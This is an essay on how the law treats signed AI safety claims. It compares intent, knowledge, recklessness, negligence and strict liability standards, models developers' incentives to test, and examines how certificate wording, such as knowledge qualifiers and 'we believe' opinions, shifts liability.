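# Signed safety claims and penalties that need no proof of intent

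## Signed safety claims and the degrees of fault the law can require

An attestation is a signed statement that a firm, or a named person inside it, makes to a regulator, a customer or the public, and that can be penalized if it is false. Tax returns and company accounts are familiar examples. Developers of AI systems now make similar safety statements about how dangerous a model is, how they tested it, and what protects people from it. Laws differ on what an accuser must prove besides the falsehood. Some require proof that the signer lied, while others penalize a signer who was careless, or even one who took every reasonable precaution.

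Suppose a developer tests a new model for dangerous capabilities and then certifies that "the test environment had no route to the public internet". The people who sign believe this, but somebody had misconfigured a network rule, and the environment could reach the internet throughout the test. Mistakes of this kind have happened at real AI laboratories. The signers did not lie, but a regulator who relied on the certificate would wrongly think the model had been contained.

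### The parts of an attestation

An attestation has six parts: the statement, the signer, the addressee, the test of falsity, the fault required and the sanction. A legislature can change any one of them without changing the others.

Because the statement in the example describes the network rather than anyone's beliefs, an honest signer can get it wrong. The signer could be the company, its head of security, or both. In the example the developer vouches for itself, but "certification" often means something else in AI policy. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by a US Commerce Department agency, includes a definition in which an independent body states that a system met criteria set in advance.

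The addressee matters because most regimes punish only material falsehoods, meaning those that bear on a decision the addressee has to make. An open route matters to a regulator deciding whether a test was safe to run, but probably not to a customer buying a spelling checker.

Whether a safety claim is false can depend on how its terms are defined. Many test environments let a model download software packages through a filtering server that blocks all other traffic. Competent engineers could disagree about whether that is a route to the public internet, and a court would have to decide unless the regime had defined the term. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a case in which definitions mattered in this way. Investors sued General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary Cruise, whose executives had called the company's cars both "fully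 driverless" and "Level 4". In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan let the claim over "Level 4" proceed, because an industry taxonomy defines the term and so gave the judge something to measure the cars against. The "fully driverless" claim failed because reasonable investors would have taken the phrase to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. The ruling came before trial and did not settle whether the "Level 4" statements were false, but it suggests that a safety claim without an agreed definition may escape penalty however strict the rule on fault.

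The two remaining parts are fault and sanction, and the wording of a certificate can mislead about both. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 94-550* (1976) lets people replace a sworn affidavit with a signed and dated declaration, "under penalty of perjury", that "the foregoing is true and correct". The crime is wilfully signing a material statement that the signer does not believe, although the declaration's wording sounds absolute. If the developer in the example had used this wording, its honest signers would have committed no perjury.

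### From intent to strict liability

American criminal lawyers usually take their terms for fault from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal statutes. The Code is not itself law, but legislatures have built on it, as the Pennsylvania General Assembly did in *General requirements of culpability*. The Code ranks four states of mind, from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Liability that requires none of them, which the Code calls absolute and most other writers call strict, ranks below all four. Proof of a more culpable state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a rule against careless false statements also covers deliberate lies.

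**Intent** is the most demanding requirement. Securities lawyers call it scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The developer in the example had no such intent, so it owes nothing.

**Knowledge** requires the signer to be aware that the statement is false. The Code also treats a signer as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. Even a foolish belief in the isolation therefore protects the signer if it is sincere, which gives firms some reason not to check too closely.

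Some statutes use the word more broadly. The False Claims Act, which penalises false demands for federal money, defines "knowingly" in the U.S. Code (2010) to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and requires no proof of specific intent to defraud. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated in *USA v. C.W. Roen Construction* (1999) that negligence and innocent mistakes are not enough. The Supreme Court has since tied the definition to what the defendant actually believed, according to a note from the law firm Severson. On that reading, the developer in the example is not liable under this Act either.

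**Recklessness** under the Code means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If an engineer had written to the signer the day before, "Nobody has reviewed the new firewall rule, and I think it may be open," a signer who read that and signed anyway would be reckless. Civil courts sometimes apply a broader, objective test. Akin Gump, another law firm, quotes the Supreme Court's account of it, which requires an unjustifiably high risk that the person either knew about or should have known about because it was so obvious. A signer who never thought about the firewall could still be liable under this test if the danger was obvious enough.

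**Negligence** does not require awareness of the risk. The Code defines it as a failure to perceive a risk that the person should have perceived, and treats that failure as criminal only if it is a gross deviation from reasonable care. Civil negligence usually requires only a lack of reasonable care. The outcome then depends on whether anyone tested the isolation, which the example has not yet specified. Trying to open an outside connection from inside the environment takes minutes. The developer was probably negligent if it never tried, but it was not negligent if it tried every method a competent firm would use and none revealed the misconfiguration.

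**Strict liability** penalizes a false statement regardless of how the error arose. A similar rule appears in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. An opinion in *Epple v. Clark*, a dispute about water in a basement, quotes the Restatement's "rule of strict liability for innocent misrepresentation" in sales, rentals and exchanges.

The table applies the five standards to four versions of the developer. In each version, the environment had a route to the internet, but the certificate stated that it had none.

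| Fault required | Tested with care, missed the error | Ran no test | Ignored a specific warning | Knew of the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if it meant to deceive |
| Knowledge | Not liable | Not liable | Liable only if it knew an open route was highly probable and did not believe otherwise | Liable |
| Recklessness | Not liable | Not liable, unless the risk was obvious and the court applies the civil test | Liable | Liable |
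| Negligence | Not liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Neither negligence nor strict liability requires proof of bad faith, and they differ only in whether a careful developer can be penalised. Under negligence, a developer that has done what a reasonable firm would do owes nothing, so further checking gives it no more protection. Its best course is to find out what a court will regard as reasonable, do that, and keep records of it. Under strict liability, those records are no defence. The developer gains from any check that lowers its expected penalty by more than the check costs, including checks that no judge would have thought to demand. It can also lower the expected penalty by signing a narrower claim, or by refusing to sign where the law allows.

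Negligence is hard to apply in a young field. A judge has to decide what counts as competent isolation of a frontier model, and the evidence about current practice comes largely from the firms whose conduct is in dispute. Strict liability removes the need for that inquiry, but it penalises some people who did nothing wrong.

### Who has to prove what

Ordinarily the accuser must prove that the statement was false, that it was material, and that the signer had whatever fault the law requires. The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. In *Addington v. Texas*, a case about commitment to a mental hospital, Chief Justice Burger (1979) described three standards. In an ordinary civil dispute over money, the claimant needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not, and the two sides share the risk of error about equally. A criminal prosecutor must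 prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because society prefers to bear nearly all of that risk itself. Some jurisdictions require an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for civil allegations of fraud, on the ground that a wrongful finding harms the defendant's reputation as well as their finances.

A rule that requires no proof of intent may therefore help the accuser in two ways. The accuser has one fewer thing to prove, and may also face a lower standard of proof, because an allegation of honest error carries little of the stigma that justified the higher one. Nobody knows how much the lower standard helps. Burger conceded that no directly relevant empirical study showed how jurors understand the three standards of proof.

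A legislature can also leave the fault standard roughly where it is and shift the burden of proof to the defendant. In England and Wales, under the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, a party whose false statement led someone to enter a contract with it and lose money owes damages as if for fraud "unless he proves" that he had reasonable ground to believe the statement, and did believe it, up to the time of the contract. If a customer bought access to the model relying on the isolation certificate and lost money as a result, the developer would have to produce its network tests. A developer with no tests would lose, and so might one that tested carefully in March, learned of the faulty rule in April and let the customer sign in May.

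Maitland Chambers' *Ticketus LLP & Ors v Craig Whyte & Ors* (2013), a barristers' summary of an English judgment, describes claims for deceit and negligent misrepresentation over a defendant's false answers on a questionnaire. For deceit, the claimant had only to show that the defendant suspected an answer might be inaccurate or neglected to inquire. For negligent misrepresentation, the defendant had to prove that he had reasonable grounds to believe his answers. Leaving the form to his solicitors would not have been a defence, because he adopted the answers when he sent them without reservation. The court concluded that he knew they were false, so these distinctions did not affect the outcome.

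Legislatures attach civil sanctions, such as damages, money penalties and injunctions, to innocent or careless falsehoods more readily than they attach criminal ones. A criminal sanction brings a conviction and perhaps prison, and the *Model Penal Code* accordingly confines absolute liability to minor "violations" and to offences outside the Code whose drafters plainly intended it. Where a criminal statute is silent on fault, the Code requires at least recklessness.

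Even so, classing a law as civil does not settle what degree of fault it requires, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980) shows. Two salesmen had falsely told investors that a lawn-care company was about to manufacture a small car. The company's lawyer telephoned their supervisor, Aaron, twice to complain, and Aaron did almost nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, sought an injunction. The appeals court held that negligence was enough, reasoning that more effective enforcement outweighed the possible harm to people under an injunction. The Supreme Court instead based its decision on the wording of the statutes. It held that the SEC must prove scienter, or intent to deceive, under the clause of the Securities Act that forbids a "scheme, or artifice to defraud", but not under the next clause,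 which forbids obtaining money by means of an "untrue statement of a material fact".

### Liability for a claim and liability for harm

The liability discussed so far is for false claims, but the phrase "strict liability for AI" usually refers to liability for harm. Tsalidis (2026) drafted a model bill that would impose such liability, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The bill declares the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that covers blasting with explosives. Developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run would be liable "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent" if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property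 damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted autonomously.

Liability under the model bill does not depend on what the developer said about safety. A developer whose isolation certificate was true is still liable under the bill if its model later helps to cause a mass poisoning, though it owes nothing for the certificate. If another developer's certificate was false but nothing escaped and nobody was hurt, a strict attestation regime would penalise that developer even though it owes nothing under the model bill.

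Liability for harm does not have to be strict either. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. So a legislature has to decide separately which event triggers the sanction and how much fault to require.

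Liability for harm and liability for false claims each leave a gap. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute defends its bill by arguing that strict liability will push developers to make models safe before release. The same document describes harms too large for any victim or insurer to absorb. A developer that could not pay for such a harm either would have less reason to prevent it than the size of the damage implies. A penalty for a false claim can be small enough to collect, and an inspector can impose it before anyone is hurt. But unless the law requires developers to make claims, they can avoid this penalty by staying silent, which would not protect them from liability for harm.

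### Why a legislature might drop intent

The main argument for not requiring proof of intent is that the developer holds the evidence. The firewall settings, the connection logs and the messages about whether anyone had checked are all on the developer's own systems, and the Future of Life Institute argues that "[v]ictims can't prove what they can't see." NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) notes that people harmed by AI systems may never bring a claim, because they can't prove, or don't even realise, that an AI system was involved.

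A signer's state of mind is even harder to prove. A regulator has to use emails and testimony to reconstruct what the signer believed on a particular day, and in a large firm the engineer who knew about the open rule may never have spoken to the executive who signed. English law had a similar problem before 1967. According to The Student Lawyer, a legal study site, many valid claims failed because claimants could not prove fraud or negligence, and Parliament responded by making the speaker justify the statement. NTIA similarly holds that firms should be responsible for proving that their AI systems perform as claimed. That position supports moving the burden of proof but does not extend to strict liability, whose place in AI law NTIA lists as an open question.

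In a comment to NTIA, The Future Society, a policy organisation, argued that absolute liability for outside auditors would wrongly presuppose that they can audit for novel risks. The objection deserves weight, and it also applies to developers that sign their own certificates. A firm can find out whether a test environment reaches the internet, but it may not be able to find out whether a model could help a skilled attacker in some way that nobody has yet thought to test. A penalty for getting that wrong would punish the firm for the limits of the science as much as for any failure of its own.

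The argument from evidence is also weaker for safety claims than for harm. A hundred deaths are visible from outside the company, so once the law no longer requires proof of fault, the remaining dispute is about causation. An open network route in a test environment may leave no trace except in the developer's own logs. Under a strict rule, the regulator does not have to prove what the signer knew, but it must still find out that the statement was false.

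## How a penalty for being wrong changes what a firm will claim and test

Before it signs a safety claim, a firm can weigh the chance that a regulator would uncover a false one, and the size of the penalty, against what the claim would earn and what checking it would cost. This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. A firm that honestly signs an unchecked claim faces much the same calculation, except that it does not know whether it is committing an offence.

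### The choice under strict liability

Suppose that a customer will buy access to the developer's model only if the developer certifies that its test environment was isolated. Four quantities decide whether the developer should sign:

- *b* is what the developer gains from making the claim.
- *p* is the developer's own estimate of the probability that the claim is false.
- *d* is the chance that a false claim is found and punished.
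- *F* is the penalty.

A developer that signs a claim without checking it gains *b* and expects to lose *pdF*, where *p* is the chance that the claim is false, *d* is the chance that a false claim is punished, and *F* is the penalty. Silence earns nothing, so signing without checking is profitable only if *p* is below *b*/(*dF*). If, to use invented figures, the gain is $20 million, the chance of punishment is one in four and the penalty is $200 million, a false claim costs $50 million on average and the threshold is 0.40. A developer that sees a one-in-three chance that its claim is false will still sign it.

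Now suppose the developer can run a test that costs *c* and always gives the right answer, and signs only if the test confirms the claim. Testing then earns (1 − *p*)*b* − *c* on average. It beats signing unchecked when *p*(*dF* − *b*) exceeds *c*, because with probability *p* the test stops the developer from signing a claim that would have earned *b* and cost *dF*. It beats silence when (1 − *p*)*b* exceeds *c*. If the test costs $3 million, the developer signs unchecked when *p* is below 0.10, tests first when *p* is between 0.10 and 0.85, and stays silent when *p* is higher. The table gives the developer's expected profit at one point in each range.

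| Probability that the claim is false | Sign unchecked | Test, then sign if confirmed | Stay silent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $17.5m | $16m | 0 | Sign unchecked |
| 0.50 | −$5m | $7m | 0 | Test |
| 0.90 | −$25m | −$1m | 0 | Stay silent |

Below 0.40, testing removes false claims, because a developer with no test available would have signed anyway. Above 0.40, that developer would have said nothing, so testing adds true claims.

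The lower threshold depends heavily on the cost of checking. Trying to open an outside connection might cost $30,000 in staff time, in which case the developer would test whenever it saw more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault. A long study of whether a model could help a skilled attacker might cost closer to $3 million. Strict liability therefore leads developers to check a lot where checks are cheap and to leave more claims unchecked where checks are expensive.

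The upper threshold assumes a developer that finds a fault can only stay silent. If it could instead close the open route for $5 million and then truthfully certify the environment for future tests, testing would be worth more than silence at every value of *p*. The repair would not, however, make a certificate about an earlier test true.

### Why a knowledge standard rewards ignorance

Under a knowledge standard, a developer that has not tested expects no penalty and earns the full $20 million whatever *p* is. Testing can only leave it worse off, because the test costs money and may reveal a fault that makes the claim too risky to sign. At *p* = 0.50, testing cuts expected profit from $20 million to $7 million. Even a free test would cut it to $10 million.

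This is another argument against requiring proof of intent, apart from the difficulty of obtaining it. A higher fine does not help, because a developer that never checked its claim never pays it. The requirement may also fail to deter deliberate lies. If having to prove knowledge reduces the chance of punishment from 0.25 to 0.05, the average fine for a lie is $10 million, less than the $20 million the lie earns.

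The argument for penalties that need no proof of intent is strongest when the alternative is a rule that requires actual knowledge, and weaker when the alternative also punishes recklessness, as the False Claims Act does. Suppose a court treats anyone who sees more than a 30% chance that a claim is false as reckless. A developer that sees a higher chance than that faces the same penalties as under strict liability, so it tests the claim, but one that sees a lower chance signs without testing.

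A recklessness standard recovers part of what a knowledge standard loses, but a regulator has to prove what probability the developer had in mind. A firm can make that difficult by never asking its engineers for an estimate. Firms also test for reasons unrelated to the certificate, such as keeping customers or avoiding liability for harm. The calculation shows only that a knowledge standard gives them no additional reason to test.

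### How much testing is enough

If courts treat a failure to test as careless, a negligence standard removes the benefit of staying ignorant. With a perfect test, it leads to the same choices as strict liability, because a developer that has tested never signs a false claim, and one that hasn't tested pays for a false claim under either rule.

The two rules lead to different amounts of testing once tests can miss faults. Suppose the $3 million test catches four faults in five and never raises a false alarm. A developer that starts at *p* = 0.50 and passes the test still has a one-in-six chance of being wrong. Under strict liability, it would pay for a second $3 million test that catches four-fifths of the faults the first one missed, because this reduces its expected penalty by more than the cost of the test and the lost sales combined. If a court regards one test as reasonable care, the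 developer stops after one, because a second would reduce its expected profit from $9 million to $5.6 million.

The difference is larger for a developer that strongly suspects a fault. At *p* = 0.90, the developer signs no claim under strict liability. Under a negligence standard that requires one test, it runs the test in the hope of passing, and nearly two-thirds of the claims it then signs are false. A court might find this conduct unreasonable, but only if it could establish what the developer believed beforehand, and a rule that needs no proof of intent was supposed to avoid that difficulty.

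The liability rule also affects which test a developer chooses. Other things being equal, a developer under strict liability prefers a test that misses fewer faults, because it pays for the ones the test misses. Under negligence, it prefers the least sensitive test that a court will accept, because it can then sell products with missed faults without penalty. Economists have found related problems in markets for certification. In *Test Design*, sellers who choose what information to provide tend to settle on simple pass/fail tests, and a social planner could do better by raising the standard for a pass. In *Imperfect Product Testing and Market Size* (1994), a small improvement in accuracy can raise the profits even of sellers with lower-quality goods.

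A court needs to know what each further test would have cost, how many faults it would have caught, and how likely a fault was at the outset to set the right standard of care. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, assumes for simplicity that courts can easily determine whether someone took due care. Even then, he finds that drivers under a negligence rule drive too much, because they owe nothing for accidents that happen despite due care. Under strict liability they pay for those accidents too, so they make only the trips that are worth the risk.

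If a developer is compared to a driver, testing corresponds to driving carefully and the number of claims it signs corresponds to miles driven. A negligence standard gives a developer that tests properly no reason to sign fewer doubtful claims. Courts could in principle also rule on the number of claims, but Shavell doubts they are competent to decide how far a person should drive. He extends the point to anything else the standard leaves out. If courts do not consider how much a firm spends on research into safety technology, a negligence rule gives it too little reason to do that research. The weak incentive for research may be the most important consideration for AI, because the tests are immature and developers are among the few organisations able to improve them.

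His argument for strict liability depends on the injurer paying exactly the loss that the accident caused, and so facing the same costs as society does. Attestation regimes rarely meet this condition, because a legislature that fines false claims has to choose *F* without knowing the harm. If *dF* is below the harm that a false claim does, developers sign too many unchecked claims. If it is far above, they withhold claims that the public would benefit from hearing.

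A fine paid to the state has one advantage over damages, because it leaves the loss with the customer who relied on the certificate, so the customer still has a reason to check it. Shavell proves that no liability rule can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, since each would have to bear the whole loss to do so.

### When courts and regulators make mistakes

A regulator that misses false claims, or a court that wrongly clears them, lowers *d*. With the figures above and a perfect test, the developer never tests once *d* falls below about 0.12. Between 0.10 and 0.12, it either signs without testing or stays silent. Below 0.10, the expected penalty is less than $20 million even for a claim that is certainly false, so the developer always signs.

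Becker's analysis suggests that the state could save money on police and courts by catching very few offenders and fining them very heavily. An offender who is neutral about risk responds only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. If the chance of punishment fell to 0.05, a penalty of $1 billion would restore the original incentives.

He also gives evidence that offenders do not behave quite like this. Studies of seven felonies in the United States found that crime usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In his theory, this means offenders like risk. The studies covered crimes such as burglary and robbery, so they are weak evidence about a company with lawyers and a risk committee, but they are a reason not to rely on large fines alone.

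Courts can also punish true claims. *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1989) made court error a subject of its own in this literature. Suppose the developer in the example has a 5% chance of wrongly paying the $200 million penalty for a true claim. Each true claim then costs it $10 million on average. Testing still becomes better than signing unchecked at 0.10, because the developer runs the same risk on its true claims whether or not it tests. But silence now becomes the best choice at 0.70 instead of 0.85. If the chance of a wrongful penalty reaches 10%, no claim is worth making, even for a developer that is certain it is right.

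The risk of wrongful penalties is a serious objection to raising the fine, which is the cheap remedy. With a $1 billion fine, a 2% chance of being punished for a true claim is enough to stop every firm from making one. Better detection does not have this drawback, so a regulator that wants a larger *dF* should generally spend money on inspectors and keep the fine moderate.

Mistakes about care have a less predictable effect. Under a vague negligence standard, each additional test improves the developer's chance of being excused, so the developer may test more than is worthwhile. It may also test less if it thinks a court will probably excuse it anyway.

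### Firms that cannot pay and managers who do not

A firm cannot lose more than it has. If the developer's assets are worth $300 million, a $1 billion fine deters the developer no more than a $300 million one. With a 0.05 chance of punishment, the expected cost of a false claim is $15 million, which is less than the gain, so the developer signs without testing. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) lists it among the central topics in the study of liability.

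The size of the firm matters less than how much of its value depends on the claim. A start-up may need a safety certificate to win the one contract that would keep it in business, so its gain from the claim may be nearly everything it is worth. If that gain equals 90% of its assets, no fine can deter it unless the chance of punishment is above 90%. A very large developer can pay almost any fine a legislature is likely to set, but a great deal of its value could also depend on a single release.

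The usual answer is to check before the event. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares suits for damages with direct safety rules. Two of its four considerations are whether the responsible party could pay in full and whether it would face a suit at all. Attestation does not remove the need for inspections or licences, and these two considerations suggest that such checks are most useful where the signer has few assets relative to the harm at stake, or where falsehoods seldom come to light.

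Managers create a different gap. The calculation so far treats the firm as one decision-maker, but the person who decides whether to sign has different gains and losses from the firm's. Suppose an executive earns a $400,000 bonus if the contract goes through and loses $1 million in pay and prospects if the firm is penalized while she is still in the job. If there is a 50% chance that she will have left by then, a claim that is certainly false costs her $125,000 on average. That is less than her bonus, so she does best by signing without testing, although the firm would do better to test at any *p* between 0.10 and 0.85.

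Personal incentives can also make someone too cautious. A head of security on a fixed salary gains nothing from the contract, so if the law fines her personally for an error, she has reason to refuse to sign any certificate that carries a risk, including many that are true and useful. A fine on the firm affects individual employees only if the firm passes it on through pay, promotion or dismissal, which requires its directors to know whether anyone had checked the claim.

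### What a signature and a silence tell the audience

The gain *b* has been fixed so far, but it depends on what the customer concludes from a signature. In the original strict liability example, with a perfect test, a developer signs only if it has confirmed the claim or thinks the claim has less than a 10% chance of being false. A customer who knew the figures could rely on the certificate to that extent. Under a knowledge standard, every untested developer signs, so the customer learns nothing from the signature and, if sensible, would stop paying for it.

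*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains how a promise to pay can stand in for information that a buyer cannot check. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. A warranty against breakdown costs the seller of a bad car more, so buyers suspect the quality of a car sold with less than a full warranty. A strict penalty on a safety claim works similarly, because the developer most likely to be wrong expects to pay the most for signing. Unlike a warranty, however, a fine usually does not compensate the buyer.

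Grossman also describes what buyers infer from silence. He imagines a seller who cannot lie but can be vague, and whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to disclose the exact number. If customers reasoned this way about safety, they would assume a silent developer was the worst in the market.

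That pressure produces more disclosure, but it also makes the penalty less effective. Suppose the stigma of silence raises the value of claiming from $20 million to $40 million. With the penalty unchanged, the developer now signs without testing up to *p* = 0.30, rather than 0.10. A regulator that makes certificates more valuable may therefore have to raise the penalty as well. In *Regulating Product Communication*, Janssen and Roy (2019) study rival firms that can lie about quality. They find that a higher fine for lying makes firms rely less on price to signal quality, but may also give them competitive reasons to disclose too much.

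The apple seller knows how many apples are in the box and can tell buyers for free. Grossman warns that his result fails when disclosure is costly. A developer, by contrast, may not have run a $3 million test, and customers cannot easily tell whether it never ran the test or is hiding a bad result.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, conclude that in this case only mandatory disclosure can lead a seller not to test and disclose. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and hidden the result, so the seller tests and publishes to avoid suspicion. When the law requires sellers to publish whatever they find, buyers can believe that a silent seller never tested. A duty to disclose test results, with no duty to test, can therefore make it safer not to test. A strict penalty counters this for developers that sign a claim, but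 it does not make a silent developer test.

Many safety claims are also matters of degree. A developer might certify that its safeguards block 90%, 95% or 99% of harmful requests. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models a sender who knows the truth, wants to seem better than it is, and faces a cost that rises ever faster with the size of the lie. Random audits with penalties are one source of such a cost. In the equilibria he studies, almost every sender exaggerates, however high the cost. Audiences expect exaggeration and discount for it, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than it was. Senders exaggerate less as the cost of lying rises, and when the cost is very high their statements come close to the truth, although the best senders still all make the highest claim on the scale.

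The comparison with strict liability is inexact, because a developer that hasn't tested its system does not know the truth and cannot choose how far to depart from it. But it suggests that a modest penalty would reduce the inflation of graded claims without ending it, so readers should keep discounting them. Kartik's main results also hold when senders can be vague or silent without penalty, but only if the audience notices vagueness and marks the sender down for it. If customers take "robust safeguards" to mean the same as "blocks 99% of harmful requests", the developer has good reason to use the first phrase, which a regulator could not easily prove false.

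## What the signed statement says

A firm that writes its own certificate can weaken a strict penalty by its choice of words. Suppose a developer's test environment had an undetected route to the public internet. Under strict liability, the developer pays the penalty if it certified that "there was no route". If it instead certified that "to the best of our knowledge, there was no route", and nobody at the firm knew of the route, the certificate is true and the developer owes nothing.

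Lawyers call those extra words a knowledge qualifier. They turn a statement about a network into a statement about what the signer knows, so a regulator who wants to prove it false has to prove what the signer knew. The firm's lawyers have used the statement's wording to restore a burden that the legislature removed from the statute. They have also restored the incentive to stay ignorant that comes with a knowledge standard.

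A "reasonable inquiry" clause makes the truth of the statement depend on the developer's care. "After reasonable inquiry, we know of no route" is false if nobody looked or if they looked carelessly, and a court has to decide how much looking was reasonable. The developer can avoid that question by stating what it did: "We ran the tests listed in Annex A and found no route."

All four wordings in the table carry the same strict penalty. In the last two columns, the developer ran the listed tests and they missed the route.

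| Wording | Tested with care, missed the error | Ran no test | Ignored a specific warning | Knew of the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There was no route" | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| "To the best of our knowledge, there was no route" | Not liable | Not liable, unless the words imply that somebody checked | Depends on whether a strong suspicion counts as knowledge | Liable |
| "After reasonable inquiry, we know of no route" | Not liable | Liable | Liable if a reasonable inquiry would have followed up the warning | Liable |
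| "We ran the listed tests and found no route" | Not liable | Liable | Literally true, perhaps misleading | Literally true, but misleading |

The second and third rows come close to a knowledge standard and a negligence standard, although the statute contains neither. A legislature that wants strict liability therefore has to prescribe the statement's wording as well as the penalty. If it allows a qualifier, it should define whose knowledge counts, because "our knowledge" could mean the signer's, the board's, or that of the engineer who changed the firewall rule.

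### Facts and procedures

A claim of present fact exposes the signer to the most liability. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan imagines a chief executive who announces that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor released a higher-resolution television a month earlier, the executive's statement is untrue, even if she didn't know about it.

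Facts about AI systems also change quickly, so a certificate needs a date and an exact description of what it covers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should require authors to attach a scope statement to each safety claim. The statement would specify which version of the system they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which monitoring and filtering components were running, and what remained uncertain. The version matters because developers often test a model whose refusals they have deliberately weakened, to see what it can do, and then release a different one, so a claim that "the model refuses these requests" could be true of only one of them.

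A claim about procedure is safer to sign because the developer can easily find out whether it ran a test. The developer might still make an honest mistake, such as testing last month's version, but better record-keeping would prevent most such errors. Strict liability is therefore easiest to defend for procedural claims.

Readers may learn very little from a procedural claim, even a true one. If the developer chooses the tests, it can pick ones it expects to pass. Developers will probably make many procedural claims under a strict regime that accepts them, and the list of tests then matters more than the penalty.

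### Judgements that turn out to be wrong

Many safety claims are expert judgements, and *Omnicare* shows how a law that needs no proof of intent can treat them. Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing-home residents. It wrote in its registration statement, the disclosure document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, that it believed its contracts complied with federal and state law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers.

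Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. That section makes a company liable for "an untrue statement of a material fact" in a registration statement, and for leaving out material facts needed to keep its statements from misleading. Buyers don't have to prove intent to deceive, and the funds expressly said they were not alleging fraud. A trial court dismissed the case because the funds had not claimed that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. An appeals court reversed, holding that the funds only had to allege that the company's stated belief was wrong.

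The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's view. Someone who writes "I believe" admits that she may be mistaken, so a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact if it turns out to be wrong. If the chief executive had said only that she believed her televisions were the sharpest, the competitor's new model would not have made her liable.

The executive would be liable if she did not hold the belief and it was also wrong. She would owe nothing if she thought she was lying but the statement was true. She would also be liable if she supported a sincere opinion with a false fact, such as a claim that the company used a patented technology when it did not. Since Section 11 requires no intent, the company would be liable even if it was honestly confused about the patent. Similarly, suppose a developer certifies that it believes its safeguards are adequate "because an outside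 team spent 400 hours trying to break them". If the team spent only 40 hours, the developer would be liable under a rule like Section 11, however sincere its belief.

An opinion can also mislead through what it leaves out. Kagan wrote that an investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects the company to have made some meaningful legal inquiry. The statement could mislead if the company had not consulted a lawyer, had received the opposite advice from its lawyers, or knew that the federal government disagreed. The court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had omitted such a fact. The funds had pointed to a warning from one of Omnicare's lawyers that a particular contract carried a "heightened risk" of liability.

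This rule resembles a duty of care, but a firm can satisfy it by being candid. The statement "We believe our conduct is lawful, although we have not asked a lawyer" would be careless, but it would not mislead anyone about the firm's inquiry. Mondaq's *Context, Reasons, Hedges and Disclaimers*, a commentary for companies, therefore concludes that a firm should either give no opinion or publish its reasons and reservations alongside the opinion. That would be a good outcome for a safety regulator, because it can learn more from a developer's reasons than from how confident the developer is.

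Under *Omnicare*, a company need not disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, so a developer could probably omit one engineer's doubts if her colleagues had considered them and disagreed. Investors who sue must also identify the particular facts the company left out, as the law firm White & Case explains. Outsiders will rarely know which internal tests a developer ran, though an inspector with access to its files might.

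Courts also read an opinion in light of "the customs and practices of the relevant industry" (the ruling, quoted by LexBlog). Lawyers have settled practices for checking whether a contract is legal, but AI developers have few equivalents, so it is unclear what inquiry a reader may assume behind "we believe the model is safe to release". A published testing standard would help clarify this.

The Wyoming Retirement System, a public pension fund, joined a brief in *Omnicare* arguing that "we believe" changes nothing, because every assertion of fact already implies that the speaker believes it. The phrase might even mislead more, since listeners will assume the belief has a basis. Kagan answers that investors notice the difference between "X is true" and "we believe X is true", particularly in a document they expect lawyers to have worded carefully. Her answer is convincing when the company picks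 its own words, but weaker when a regulator prints "we believe" on a compulsory form, because readers then can't tell from the phrase how sure the signer is. *Omnicare* also interprets only one securities statute, and a court reading an AI law could treat the phrase differently.

### Omissions and materiality

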